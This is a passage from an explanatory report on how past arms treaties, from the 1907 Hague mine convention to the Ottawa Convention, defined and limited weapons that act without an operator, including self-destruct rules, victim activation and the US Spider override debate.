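# Where past arms treaties drew the line on weapon autonomy, and why

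## Weapons that act without an operator, and what a treaty definition does

An autonomous weapon is one that, once switched on, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Most official definitions are similar. The US Department of Defense applies the term to any system that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an ...". *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026), a paper by an international lawyer, cites this definition alongside a similar one from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). An autonomous weapon doesn't have to use artificial intelligence. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, notes that a set of predefined rules can be enough, and it counts landmines among the most common weapons with autonomous functions.

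Weapons of this general kind are therefore much older than the computer. A naval mine explodes when a ship strikes it, by which time the crew that laid it may be far away. Governments have had rules for such mines since 1907 and later added treaties on landmines and on cluster munitions, which are bombs, shells and rockets that release many smaller explosives called submunitions. No treaty yet covers autonomous weapons as a category. *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that 128 states agreed in November 2026 to spend two years drafting an international instrument. The agreement fell well short of the binding ban that many of them wanted.

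### The steps of an attack

To use force against a target, a person or a machine has to detect an object, identify it, select it and engage it. Detecting means registering that something is there, for example when a radar echo stands out from the clutter. Identifying means matching the object to a description. Selecting means choosing it over other objects or over holding fire, and engaging means using force against it.

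Sari counts at least five senses of "identify" in diplomats' debates, from simply detecting an object to the legal finding that it is a lawful target. The most common sense now is matching an object against a stored description, usually called a target profile. A profile can be as crude as the weight that pushes down a pressure plate, or as detailed as a library of enemy radar signals.

Much of the work of targeting comes before activation, the human act that arms or launches the weapon, at least in a large military. In NATO's procedure for planned strikes, which Sari describes, political leaders approve the kinds of target that planners may consider, and intelligence staff locate and describe candidates. Reviewers then check that each candidate is a lawful military objective under international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war. Commanders rank the candidates that pass.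 Just before firing, the unit that carries out the strike must still confirm that the object it is about to hit is the one on the list.

Machines can take over parts of this sequence. The US military's Project Maven already uses software to detect and track objects in drone video and satellite images. But Sari finds no existing system that automates the whole sequence, and a weapon in the field has much less computing power and information than a headquarters. The weapon tends to perform only the last steps. People set the target profile and the area, and after activation the weapon scans, matches and fires. People can also keep those last steps. An operator who watches a video link and presses a button to fire performs all four functions after launch. With a tripwire mine, the soldier who lays it and leaves performs none of them.

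Homing on a target is different from selecting one. When a pilot finds a particular air-defence radar and fires a missile that homes on its signal, the pilot has chosen a specific target and the missile only steers. The Israeli-made Harpy also homes on radar signals. It is a loitering munition, an unmanned aircraft with a built-in warhead that waits over an area and dives on a target. Its operators choose a class of targets, any radar whose signal matches the stored library, and the Harpy finds one without anyone confirming the match. The two weapons' sensors work on much the same principle, but on Sari's account only the Harpy selects a target.

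### Nine weapons, and no obvious place to divide them

The four functions can fall to people or to machinery in many combinations.

| Weapon | What people do | What the weapon does alone |
|---|---|---|
| Drifting naval mine | Release it into the sea | Explodes when a hull touches it |
| Tripwire mine | Lay it and stretch the wire | Explodes when anyone disturbs the wire |
| Command-detonated directional charge | Aim it, watch the ground in front and fire it | Nothing until someone fires it |
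| Top-attack anti-vehicle mine | Place it near a route | Senses a passing vehicle and launches a warhead that strikes from above |
| Sensor-fuzed artillery shell | Fire it at an area where they expect vehicles | Releases submunitions that scan the ground and fire if they find a vehicle |
| Homing missile | Choose a target and launch | Steers onto the target with its own sensor |
| Phalanx | Switch a warship's radar-guided gun to automatic | Finds, tracks and shoots at incoming missiles and aircraft |
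| Aegis | Set rules for which radar contacts a warship's missiles may engage | In its most automatic mode, launches at contacts that fit the rules |
| Harpy loitering munition | Load radar signatures and send it to an area | Searches for a matching radar and dives on it |

Each of these weapons closely resembles another. With a tripwire instead of a firing switch, the same directional charge becomes victim-activated, meaning that the person it harms sets it off. The ICRC uses this trait to distinguish anti-personnel mines from most other weapons, which somebody has to aim and fire. If sensors that respond to a heavy engine replace the tripwire and a launcher is added, the weapon is close to a top-attack mine. The sensor-fuzed shell searches in a similar way, but from the air and for seconds instead of weeks.

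A homing missile seems clearly distinct from the Harpy when a person chooses its target. Sari points out that the missile becomes similar to the Harpy if the crew widens the release settings so that the seeker may lock on to any member of a class within a search area.

The order in which the nine weapons rank also depends on the measure. Aegis ranks highest and the drifting mine lowest by how much the machine computes. The mines rank highest by how long a weapon stays dangerous with nobody watching, and Phalanx ranks much lower on this measure than on the first because its crew is on board the same ship and can switch it off.

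People who classify such weapons disagree even about simple ones like mines. UNODA includes mines, but Sari excludes them because they typically apply no discriminating criteria and merely react to what happens around them. That reasoning fits a tripwire well, but it fits the top-attack mine less well because sensors that ignore a pedestrian and respond to a truck do apply a criterion. So does a pressure plate that only a vehicle's weight can push down.

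In *The Killer Robots Are Here*, the legal scholar Crootof (2015) sorted weapons into inert, automated, semi-autonomous and autonomous, and argued that autonomous ones were already in service, citing fire-and-forget missiles and sea mines that release torpedoes. The United Kingdom took a narrower view in 2018. It told other governments that the Phalanx gun can detect targets that fit its controller's parameters but cannot both detect and select them on its own reasoning. By that test, Phalanx is not autonomous, even though it runs the whole engagement, from search to kill assessment, without operator input.

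All sides know roughly what Phalanx does, but they disagree about which feature should count in a definition, which engineering facts alone cannot settle.

### Four treaties that regulate the behaviour without naming it

Hague Convention VIII of 1907 restricts automatic submarine contact mines in order to protect merchant ships and fishermen (Petrova, 2025, *Humanitarian Arms Control I*). It forbids states to lay unanchored mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control, and anchored mines unless they become harmless when they break loose.

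The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a framework treaty whose protocols each cover one kind of weapon. Its members decide by consensus. Its Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has discussed autonomous weapons since 2017.

The CCW's original mine protocol proved too weak for the landmine problem of the following years, so CCW members adopted a stricter version on 3 May 1996, which took effect on 3 December 1998, according to UNODA's *CCW Amended Protocol II*. Amended Protocol II regulates mines and booby-traps but does not ban mines outright. According to UNODA's summary, anti-personnel mines must contain enough metal for ordinary detectors to find them, and mines scattered by aircraft or artillery must be able to self-destruct and self-deactivate. Self-destruction blows the mine up after a set time, while self-deactivation makes it inert once a part it needs, such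 as its battery, is permanently exhausted.

The Ottawa Convention bans the use, stockpiling, production and transfer of anti-personnel mines and obliges its members to destroy their stocks. In December 1997, 122 governments signed it in Ottawa, according to *Anti-Personnel Landmines*, a page from CMAC, Cambodia's mine-clearance agency.

The Convention on Cluster Munitions (2008) similarly bans weapons that scatter submunitions over a wide area, many of which fail to explode and then remain a danger, as landmines do. Sympathetic governments and campaign groups negotiated it outside the CCW, in the Oslo process. Petrova records that the United States, Russia and China opposed both it and the Ottawa Convention.

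None of the four treaties defines autonomy. About the closest they come is "automatic", which the 1907 text applies to its mines, and "automatically-functioning", which the 2008 text applies to a self-destruction mechanism. But all four govern what a weapon may do once people no longer control it.

### What a definition does

A definition in a weapons treaty determines which objects the treaty's rules cover, but it does not itself forbid anything. In the Ottawa Convention, for example, Article 2 defines an anti-personnel mine, while Article 1 contains the prohibition, which commits each member "never under any circumstances" to use, make, keep or transfer one. Article 3 makes exceptions that let members keep a few mines to train people in detecting and clearing them, and transfer mines for destruction.

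A treaty's definition of a weapon is separate from its rules for that weapon, so treaties with nearly identical definitions can have very different results. Amended Protocol II and the Ottawa Convention both define a mine as a munition that explodes because of the presence, proximity or contact of a person or vehicle. The Protocol allows mines subject to restrictions, while the Ottawa Convention prohibits anti-personnel mines.

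Treaties can also permit a weapon through an exception or an exclusion, which are easy to confuse. An exception lifts a rule for a stated purpose but keeps the weapon within the definition, while an exclusion removes the weapon from the definition. The *Convention on Cluster Munitions* has both.

The treaty's definition of a cluster munition excludes shells that release smoke or flares, so the treaty does not restrict member states from building them, selling them or firing them in battle. A cluster bomb that an army keeps for training clearance teams is still a cluster munition, but it falls under an exception. The army may hold only the minimum number that the training requires, and nobody may use them in combat. The government must also file a detailed report on them by 30 April of the following year.

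A manufacturer would much prefer an exclusion, which helps explain why delegations spend so long on definitions. Crootof argues more generally that a legal definition depends on its purpose, and that another legal regime might reasonably define the same weapons differently. A government could accept a very wide definition of autonomous weapons if it required only careful testing, but strongly oppose the same wording if it led to a ban. Some of the disagreement over whether Phalanx is autonomous is probably about what would happen to it if it were classified that way.

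### Tests of design, capability and use

Drafters also have to choose what kind of fact brings a weapon within a treaty's scope. The landmine and cluster munition treaties mostly rely on design. The Ottawa Convention, for example, defines an anti-personnel mine as one "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person". Officials can apply a design test to a stored weapon, before it hurts anyone, by examining the weapon, its drawings and its manuals. But soldiers can modify weapons, and makers can describe a product's purpose in whatever way suits them.

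Canada's legislation on the Ottawa Convention appears to guard against this. Justice Canada's published text covers mines "designed, altered or intended" to explode in this way, so a munition altered after it leaves the factory can still count as a mine.

A capability test classifies a weapon by what it can do, whatever its maker intended. The working description of autonomous weapons that the GGE agreed in September 2026 uses this test. According to an automatic United Nations transcript of the closing day, the group's chair said, "What matters is what a system is capable of doing." Such a test is harder to evade through labelling. It also covers more systems, because one with an automatic mode has the capability even when its crew leaves that mode off.

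Under a use test, legality depends on what people do with the weapon. Hague Convention VIII forbids states to lay contact mines off an enemy's coast and ports "with the sole object of intercepting commercial shipping". The same mine in the same place is lawful under that article if the navy also intends to sink a warship, and a navy can nearly always claim that purpose.

A word or two can determine which test a treaty applies. Amended Protocol II defines a mine as a munition "placed under, on or near the ground", whereas the Ottawa Convention says "designed to be placed". This is probably because the Protocol mainly regulates how armies lay mines, while the Ottawa Convention also bans stockpiles, so its definition has to cover a mine that is still in its crate.

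The three tests can give different results for the same weapon. A directional charge, for example, may come with both a hand switch and a fitting for a tripwire. Under a use test, it is a victim-activated weapon only while soldiers have the wire attached. Under a capability test, it is one from the time it is made, because it can take a tripwire. Under a design test, the result depends on what the maker intended the fitting for, and two governments that own the same charge could read the same manual and disagree.

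## Limits on how long a weapon may act alone

The oldest way to restrict unsupervised weapons is to let armies and navies leave them to act alone only if they become harmless soon enough. Hague Convention VIII set this condition for naval mines in 1907, and Amended Protocol II set it in much more detail for landmines in 1996.

### One hour for a drifting mine

Article 1 of the Hague Convention, as published by the State Department, requires a drifting contact mine to become harmless at most one hour after the person who laid it stops controlling it. An anchored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose, and a torpedo once it has missed its target.

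The hour starts when control ends, which is not necessarily when the mine enters the water. The Convention doesn't define control. Mines that an operator on shore fires through an electric cable fall outside the rule because they aren't automatic. The British naval delegate, Captain Ottley, told the conference that nobody could object to those mines, according to Higgins's 1909 commentary, *The Hague Peace Conferences and Other International Conferences*.

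Mines that stay on their anchors have no fixed deadline for becoming harmless. Under Article 3, the warring states need only "do their utmost" to make them harmless within a limited time. If the states stop watching the mines, they must warn shipping "as soon as military exigencies permit".

### What the delegates argued over in 1907

The delegates had in mind the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05. Thousands of mines around Russia's eastern ports damaged merchant ships during and after the fighting, according to Chatham House's *International Law Applicable to Naval Mines* (2014), the summary of a workshop of legal experts. China said at the conference that mines had killed hundreds of its fishermen and sailors, The Press reported in *The Peace Conference* (1907).

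Britain wanted to ban unanchored mines outright, and a US draft would have done the same. Italy proposed the one-hour limit instead. Its naval delegate, Captain Castiglia, argued that mines were a cheap defence for states with weak navies, and that a weaker ship might save itself by dropping them in the path of a stronger pursuer. Japan proposed an amendment to the same effect, and Britain accepted it. An hour would give the fleeing ship time to escape, and merchant ships that came through later would be safe.

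Germany objected to the one-hour limit on floating mines. Admiral Siegel agreed that an anchored mine should become harmless once it broke loose, but thought floating mines limited to one hour would be useless to a weak fleet in retreat. Yet the German delegation then offered to give up floating mines for five years, as a concession to public opinion. Higgins records that 15 delegations voted for the offer, 9 voted against and 14 abstained. The committee treated the vote as inconclusive, returned to the one-hour rule and adopted it.

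Delegates had much more trouble agreeing where navies could lay mines. An early draft set a limit of three miles from the coast, or ten miles off naval ports, but the three-mile rule passed by only 15 votes to 11, with 10 abstentions. The revised draft kept only rules that had won an absolute majority, so it dropped these limits. The committee also deleted a rule that anchored mines farther out to sea must become harmless within two hours. The British delegate Sir Ernest Satow had called this rule impracticable.

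The time limit on drifting mines probably survived because it restricted navies less. It affected how they built mines but left them free to lay them almost anywhere. Satow told the final session that neutral ships' right to safe passage should outweigh a warring state's temporary use of the sea, and that the Convention did not adequately protect that right. Baron Marschall von Bieberstein of Germany answered that sailors must be able to obey the rules even in exceptional circumstances, or respect for the law would suffer.

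### The rule in the world wars and since

Article 6 was one of two clauses that weakened the rule from the start. It let states that did not yet own suitable mines convert their stocks "as soon as possible". Satow proposed deadlines of one year for unanchored mines and three for anchored ones, but the proposal failed with 17 votes in favour. Higgins thought Article 6 in effect nullified Article 1, since a government could always claim it lacked the money or the time.

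Article 7 made the Convention apply only if every state fighting in a war was a party to it. Russia had not signed, so when it entered the First World War in 1914, the Convention strictly speaking ceased to bind anyone in that war. It has not strictly applied in any war since.

Levie (1972), in *Mine Warfare and International Law*, considers that the mining campaigns of both world wars amply showed that the 1907 rules were insufficient. That judgement covers the whole Convention, and much of the weakness lay outside the one-hour limit. For example, a navy could fill the high seas with anchored mines without breaking Article 1.

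Modern bottom mines lie on the seabed and respond to a passing ship's magnetic field, noise or pressure rather than to contact. On the Chatham House workshop's reading, the 1907 treaty doesn't cover them and only the general law of war applies. Plotnikov, writing about the Black Sea, argues that the treaty does cover them. Sweden proposed a CCW protocol on naval mines several times, but according to *Naval mines* (2017), it found little international support.

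Many lawyers nevertheless now regard the Convention's rules as customary law, which binds states whether or not they joined the treaty. Pedrozo (2024) takes this view in *Use of Naval Mines During an International Armed Conflict* and applies the rules to the mines seen in the Black Sea, which appear to be moored or floating contact mines.

### Fences and timers on land

*Amended Protocol II* covers mines on land but not anti-ship mines. An army laying anti-personnel mines by hand may use ones that self-destruct and have a back-up that deactivates them. It may use long-lived mines only if it marks the edge of the area, keeps civilians out with a fence or other means, and has soldiers monitor it.

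Mines in a marked area may stay live for decades. Before an army abandons the area, it must clear the mines or hand the area over to another state's forces that accept the same duties. If an enemy attack drives the army out, these duties do not apply until it regains control.

Amended Protocol II requires all remotely delivered anti-personnel mines to have both a self-destruction mechanism and a backup self-deactivation feature. It doesn't allow fencing as an alternative, presumably because an army can hardly fence mines that it scatters from aircraft or artillery over ground the enemy holds. Mines thrown less than 500 metres by a launcher on land don't count as remotely delivered, so their user can still choose between fencing the area and using mines with both features.

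| Type of mine | Time limit | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-personnel, hand-laid, in a marked area | None | Marking, fencing or similar protection, monitoring, and clearance before the army leaves |
| Anti-personnel, hand-laid, elsewhere | 30 days, with a back-up by day 120 | Self-destruction and self-deactivation |
| Anti-personnel, throwing fragments in an arc of under 90 degrees | 72 hours without marking or fencing | Close to the unit that placed it, with soldiers keeping civilians out |
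| Anti-personnel, remotely delivered | 30 days, with a back-up by day 120 | Self-destruction and self-deactivation |
| Anti-vehicle, remotely delivered | Until it no longer serves its military purpose | Self-destruction or neutralization plus a back-up, "to the extent feasible" |
| Anti-vehicle, hand-laid | None | The Protocol's general rules on precautions, recording and clearance |

The terms for anti-vehicle mines are much looser. The army that scattered the mines judges what was feasible and when their purpose has ended.

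The Protocol closes one gap in the timer rule by forbidding self-deactivating mines whose anti-handling device can keep working after the mine has deactivated. An anti-handling device sets off the mine when someone tampers with it, so one that outlasted the rest of the mine could kill the person who came to clear it.

### What the limits mean for 1,000 mines

If an aircraft scatters 1,000 anti-personnel mines and all of them arm, the Protocol's Technical Annex allows no more than 10%, or 100 mines, to fail to self-destruct within 30 days. By day 120, no more than one in 1,000 may still function as a mine.

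The second figure limits the combined failure rate of both mechanisms to 1 in 1,000. If self-destruction only just meets the standard and leaves 100 of 1,000 mines, the back-up has to disable at least 99 of them. If self-destruction leaves only 10, the back-up can fail in one. A very good battery cut-off can therefore make up for a mediocre timer, as long as the timer fails in no more than 10% of mines.

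One way to compare the danger of minefields over time is to multiply the number of live mines by the days they stay live. In the worst case the Annex allows, 1,000 self-destructing mines stay live for 30 days, 100 of them stay live for another 90, and one remains live after that. This field accumulates 39,000 mine-days in the first 120 days and about 42,500 in ten years. A field of 1,000 mines without timers reaches 39,000 mine-days on day 39 and, if nobody clears it, 3.65 million in ten years.

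These standards cover how manufacturers design and build mines, but don't guarantee how a particular batch will perform in mud or snow. A mine that has stopped functioning still contains its explosive, so a clearance team that finds one probably has to treat it as live.

The Protocol set the kind of conversion deadline that Satow failed to get in 1907. Governments could delay compliance for older mines for up to nine years after the Protocol took effect in December 1998. In the meantime, their scattered anti-personnel mines needed only one of the two mechanisms. Belarus made a declaration under this clause in 2004, according to Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database.

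### How well self-destructing mines have worked

The US Department of Defense reports much better success rates than the Annex requires: 99.99% for self-destruction and 99.999% for self-deactivation within 120 days, based on proving-ground tests of about 67,000 mines. The first rate means one failure in 10,000, whereas the Annex allows one in ten. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative US think tank that opposes the Ottawa Convention, quotes the Department's figures in a paper from around 2010.

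The second figure, a claimed failure rate of one in 100,000, would be difficult to establish by testing alone. Even if the back-up had never failed in 67,000 trials, the usual 95% upper bound on its failure rate would be about one in 22,000. The department presumably combined its test results with engineering calculations, such as how fast the batteries run down.

The 1991 Gulf War was a much harder test for self-destructing mines. US forces brought more than 2.2 million mines of all types, out of a stockpile of 19 million, according to *Military Operations*, a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO. They used only self-destructing ones, about 118,000, according to *Lessons learned using landmines in war with Iraq*, by the watchdog group POGO. About 12 of these should have failed to self-destruct at the proving-ground rate, while as many as 11,800 could have failed at the Annex's limit.

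GAO's *Military Operations* (2002) lists the effect of the self-destructing mines in that war as unknown. The Department of Defense disputed the draft, complaining of factual inaccuracies and speculation. The 99.99% figure is therefore best read as a test result. Mines dropped from a fast-moving aircraft onto soft sand may well do worse, and even a 1% failure rate would have left more than 1,000 of them in the desert.

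### The US case for short-lived mines

US policy calls a mine "persistent" if it isn't designed to self-destruct and self-deactivate. The distinction rests on the view that landmines are a humanitarian problem mainly because they stay active after a war ends, so an army can deal with most of the problem and keep the military benefit by giving up only persistent mines.

The Heritage Foundation supports this with two studies. The US National Research Council concluded that the country's self-destructing mines did not endanger noncombatants "more than other weapons of war". A NATO study drew on simulations, including one in which an isolated US platoon defended a position against about seven times its number. The attackers lost 94% of their force and never overran the position when it had a minefield, but lost 25% and overran it every time when it had none. An outnumbered unit on foot is close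 to the best case for mines, so the result is weaker evidence of their value in other kinds of fighting.

The paper also argues that scattered mines have no ready substitute, because they land hundreds or thousands of yards from the nearest US soldier, who could not see when to set them off even with a remote trigger. But it overstates how strict the existing law is when it says that the Protocol requires all anti-personnel mines to self-destruct. The Protocol exempts hand-laid mines in marked areas.

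In 2004 the Bush administration decided to end all use of persistent mines after 2010, including anti-vehicle mines. This went further than the Protocol, which sets no time limit for hand-laid anti-vehicle mines and allows persistent anti-personnel mines behind a fence. The policy set no end date for short-lived mines.

Later presidents disagreed about whether the timer was enough. According to the Arms Control Association, a Washington research group, the Obama administration banned the production and acquisition of anti-personnel mines in 2014, along with their use outside the Korean Peninsula. The administration also said it intended to join the Ottawa Convention eventually. In 2020 the Trump administration allowed production and deployment anywhere in the world, although no new use or production was known during that term. The Biden administration largely restored the 2014 approach in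 2022.

All of these policies were compatible with Amended Protocol II, which the United States ratified in 1999. As long as the country stays outside the Ottawa Convention, a president can allow or forbid short-lived anti-personnel mines without breaking a treaty.

### Who is hit before the timer runs out

Supporters of a ban objected to short-lived mines regardless of how often the timers failed, because such a mine works like any other until its timer runs out. Its pressure plate or tripwire responds the same way to a soldier and a child.

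When governments negotiated the Ottawa Convention in 1997, Australia proposed an exemption for mines whose effects could be limited exclusively to combatants. Maslen and Herby, who attended for the ICRC, report in *An international ban on anti-personnel mines* (1998) that the other delegations rejected the proposal, in part because they didn't believe that any such mine existed or was under development. The convention makes no exception for short-lived mines.

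In a foreword for UNODA (2019), Jody Williams, who won the Nobel Peace Prize with the campaign for the mine ban, made the broader complaint that the CCW's original mine protocol put the needs of armies ahead of civilian lives and limbs.

How much the objection matters depends on where civilians are during the fighting. Thirty days of live mines might hurt no civilians on an empty desert front, but a road out of a besieged town may be busiest during those days. The timer mainly protects people who come back later. For those who are there at the time, the Protocol relies on other measures, such as advance warning of scattered mines that may affect civilians, though an army can skip the warning if "circumstances do not permit".

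The experts at the Chatham House workshop took a similar view of the naval rules. They thought that a mine able to discriminate should be programmed to attack only lawful targets, and so would not need to go dead when it broke loose. On that reasoning, a time limit makes up for a weapon's inability to choose its targets, but only partly, because a drifting mine can still hit a fishing boat in the hour before it goes dead. Pedrozo, citing the US Navy's legal handbook, says that the law already forbids free-floating contact mines that nobody can direct at a military objective.

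## Who sets the weapon off: the Ottawa Convention

The Ottawa Convention separates banned weapons from lawful ones mainly by who sets them off. It bans mines set off by the victim, including short-lived ones, but allows the same explosive if a soldier decides when to fire it.

### The three conditions in Article 2

Article 2, whose text appears in the Arms Control Association's *The Ottawa Landmine Treaty*, defines a mine and an anti-personnel mine, and together the definitions set three conditions. The munition must be "designed to be placed under, on or near the ground or other surface area", it must be "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person", and it must be one that "will incapacitate, injure or kill" at least one person.

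The placement condition covers a mine in the soil, on a path or strapped to a tree, however it got there. According to the ICRC's *Banning Anti-Personnel Mines* (1998), the definition includes mines that soldiers lay in marked fields and mines that they scatter from a distance. The definition excludes ordinary bombs and shells, because they explode on arrival, and anything that attacks from the air.

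The words "designed to be placed" cover stockpiles, but Maslen and Herby also trace them to governments that wanted the convention to cover improvised devices. On Australia's initiative, the negotiators accepted that any device someone improvises or adapts to work as an anti-personnel mine counts as one, although "designed" seems to suit a factory product better than a home-made bomb. An artillery shell that an armed group wires to a pressure plate is therefore an anti-personnel mine.

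The activation condition covers both touch and sensing from a distance. "Contact" includes a footstep or a pull on a wire, while "presence" and "proximity" cover sensors that react without being touched. The condition excludes charges fired by an operator and munitions that go off without anyone triggering them. The National Research Council's *Alternative Technologies to Replace Antipersonnel Landmines* (2001), a study of possible replacements for US mines, considered submunitions with fuzes that would go off at random moments. Scattered over a field of anti-tank mines, these "popcorn" munitions would deter soldiers from walking in to clear it. The idea came from the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation, which, according to UNODA, was one of the six groups that founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL).

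The National Research Council judged that popcorn would comply with the Ottawa Convention. No victim triggers it, but no operator chooses when it explodes either, so a ban on victim activation isn't quite a requirement of human control. The Convention on Cluster Munitions would probably now bar its members from using such a weapon. The council also warned that some mine replacements that appeared to comply with the Ottawa Convention might be less humane than the self-destructing mines the United States already had.

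The harm condition excludes tripwires that only set off a flare or a siren. The council thought it excluded much more. It considered munitions that fire rubber balls or throw a net over whoever trips them acceptable, because they aren't lethal. It said the same of a proposed Taser munition that would deliver 50,000 volts to an intruder up to six metres away. This is hard to reconcile with the convention's text, which says "incapacitate" as well as "kill". The study calls the shock incapacitating and says repeated shocks could extend the effect to several hours.

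### How the drafters removed "primarily"

Amended Protocol II counts a mine as anti-personnel only if it is "primarily designed" to be exploded by a person. The ICRC feared that governments would abuse the word "primarily". If both a truck and a pedestrian could set off a mine, its owner could say it was mainly for stopping trucks, and so avoid the Protocol's stricter rules for anti-personnel mines. Without "primarily", a mine counts as anti-personnel if being set off by a person is one of its functions, even if it is not the main one.

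Austria drafted the Ottawa Convention, and its first draft, in late 1996, kept the Protocol's definition of an anti-personnel mine. When 111 governments discussed the text in Vienna in February 1997, they divided about evenly over whether to change the definition. The ICRC and the ICBL pressed hard to delete the word "primarily" from it. Maslen and Herby report that even some governments that wanted to keep the definition admitted it was ambiguous.

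Austria's second draft, of 14 March, dropped the word "primarily" and instead exempted anti-vehicle mines with anti-handling devices. Austria took this exemption from a statement in which Germany and more than 20 other delegations had explained, when they adopted the Protocol, what "primarily" meant to them. In effect, the draft kept only the use of the word that those governments had openly defended.

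At the next conference, in Brussels in June, Ethiopia and others welcomed the change. Sweden and the United Kingdom were justifiably uneasy about a discrepancy between the two treaties. A state that belongs to both now works with two definitions of an anti-personnel mine, and a mine with two purposes could meet one but not the other.

### What the United States asked for in Oslo

The United States had stayed out of the drafting. On 18 August 1997, two weeks before the final negotiations opened in Oslo, it announced it would take part. It wanted above all to keep its mixed mine systems and its mines in Korea.

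A mixed system scatters anti-tank and anti-personnel mines together. The anti-personnel mines keep enemy soldiers from walking up to the anti-tank mines and clearing a path for their tanks. According to a U.S. Congress report, the military wants to keep its self-deactivating anti-personnel mines for this reason.

The US delegation tried to fit these small mines into the exemption for anti-handling devices. The draft required such a device to be part of the anti-tank mine, linked or attached to it, or placed under it. The United States proposed to add "or near". According to the Arms Control Association, this change would have kept three US anti-tank systems from being banned. It would also have extended the exemption from devices that respond only to tampering to small mines that lie a few metres away and go off when anyone walks into them.

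Other delegations wanted to know what distance counted as "near". *Stage Three Of The Ottawa Process* (Velin, 1997), a report from the conference, quotes a negotiator who compared the proposal to "painting the word 'dog' on the side of a cow".

The US proposal on Korea would have exempted activities in support of a United Nations command where that command had concluded an armistice. This described Korea and little else, without naming it. When the proposal failed, the United States asked for the right to defer parts of the treaty for nine years. President Clinton argued that the mines along the demilitarized zone were a key part of the defence against North Korea, according to DVIDS's *U.S. Will Not Sign Land Mine Ban* (1997). The Institute for Policy Studies counts five US amendments, including an opt-out clause, and says that the United States would sign only if all of them were accepted.

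The rules in Oslo made it easier to refuse American demands than it would have been in the CCW, where any one government can block a decision. A two-thirds majority could adopt text, and about a third of the full participants were African states, including badly mined countries such as Angola and Mozambique. Velin reports that these states united behind a ban without exceptions, so the United States could not win the majority it needed. Australia, Germany and Spain would have accepted some of the American demands. Canada's prime minister telephoned Clinton to discuss dropping all of them except a long deferral, which the ICBL and the firmest supporters of a ban denounced.

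Delegates also doubted that concessions would gain them much. Russia and China were not going to sign any clear ban, and a text weak enough to satisfy the United States would not have attracted them either. The United States withdrew rather than lose a vote. Clinton announced on 17 September that it would not sign, and the conference adopted the convention the next day.

The US and British delegations lost a related argument over the preamble. They held that a well-made mine could be acceptable, so they did not want the preamble to suggest that anti-personnel mines are indiscriminate in principle. The final preamble bases the ban partly on the principle that armies must distinguish civilians from combatants. Under that principle, the problem is that either a civilian or a soldier can set off the mine, and adding a timer does not change that.

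The dispute over packaging continued in Washington, where presidential policy ruled out anti-personnel mines outside Korea after 2003 unless they were part of a mixed system with anti-tank mines. The army fired the two types in separate artillery shells, so the Pentagon proposed to load both into one. The National Research Council saw no significant military advantage in the combined shell. It pointed out that adding anti-personnel mines would turn an anti-tank shell that complied with the Ottawa Convention into one that did not, and recommended stopping the project.

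### One charge with different triggers

The best-known directional charge is the American Claymore, a small plate of explosive that soldiers stand on the ground and aim where they expect people to approach. It throws fragments 40 to 60 metres across a 60-degree arc, according to Human Rights Watch's *Development and Production of New Landmines*, and US Army tests found that it can be dangerous up to 300 metres away. The United States has made 7.8 million Claymores since 1960. The convention treats a Claymore fired by a soldier differently from one set off by a tripwire.

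| Trigger on the charge | What happens when a person approaches | Under the Ottawa Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Cable and hand switch | Nothing, unless the soldier fires | Lawful |
| Radio link to a laptop | Nothing, unless the operator fires | Lawful |
| Tripwire that alerts an operator | The operator looks and decides | Lawful |
| Tripwire on a pull or tension-release fuze | The person disturbs the wire and the charge explodes | Banned |
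| Seismic fuze | The charge explodes as footsteps come close | Banned |

The tripwire that only alerts someone comes from a proposal in the same National Research Council study for a three-shot Claymore. The wire would turn on a camera, and a distant observer would decide whether to fire each shot. So a tripwire makes a charge illegal only if the wire can fire the charge.

The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* confirms that the convention allows command-detonated devices but bans the same munition if a footstep or a tripwire sets it off. The textual reason is that an operator's decision is not "the presence, proximity or contact of a person". The humanitarian reason is that an operator can hold fire when a child walks down the path. Docherty of Human Rights Watch gave CCW members a version of this argument in *Statement on International Humanitarian Law, CCW meeting on lethal autonomous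 weapons systems* (2018), saying that victim-activated mines are more dangerous because no operator controls when they explode and whom they kill, and that governments should ban autonomous weapons on similar grounds.

The convention supports this argument, though less than it may seem to. Article 2 does not set a standard for the operator's judgement, or require the operator to see the target or check that it is a soldier. Human Rights Watch itself raised the problem in 2005 over Matrix, a US system for firing Claymores by radio from a laptop, which the army was preparing to send to Iraq. It asked how soldiers would identify people from far away. The army's programme manager answered that Matrix had no tripwires, used sensors to detect intruders and relied on visual identification. A State Department official said that Matrix was not a landmine, which would be correct under Article 2 even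 if the operator fired at every shape on the screen.

The convention also bans stockpiling, which raises the question of how to classify a charge in storage. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines in Ukraine* (2015) treats Soviet-made MON charges and OZM-72 mines, which soldiers can set up for either command or victim activation, as prohibited when used with a pull, tension-release or seismic fuze. Its later inventory of mines in Ukraine, Human Rights Watch (2022), simply lists the MON-50 as "Tripwire/command". Although the convention refers to a mine's design, the test in practice for these charges is which fuze soldiers attach.

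A government can therefore keep a stock of directional charges while it belongs to the convention and have anti-personnel mines soon after it leaves. Finland bought such charges, along with drones, night-vision equipment and newer anti-tank mines, to replace the anti-personnel mines it gave up, according to Euromaidan Press' *Helsinki plans domestic landmine manufacturing* (2026). Its withdrawal took effect on 10 January 2026, and conscripts were already training by early February. *In Finland's forests, soldiers re-learn how to lay anti-personnel mines* (Rabechault, 2026) describes one of them stretching a thin wire between two pine trees to a hidden mine about 20 metres away. Finland doesn't expect the first newly made mines until 2027, so the conscripts were presumably practising with something the army already owned.

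### Spider and the battlefield override

The US Army developed Spider to replace its long-lived mines, mainly with Korea in mind. Soldiers place the munitions by hand, and each one throws out a web of tripwires. When somebody touches a wire, a signal goes to an operator, who decides whether to fire.

The US commander in Korea asked for a way to take the operator out. The Pentagon called the resulting software feature "target activation", and most others called it the battlefield override. Once the operator switched it on, whoever touched a wire would set off the munition. The National Research Council lists three arguments for it:

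- A very large attack might present more targets than one operator could handle.
- Soldiers who had to retreat under fire could leave the field working behind them.
- The munitions could guard anti-tank mines in places where nobody was available to watch.

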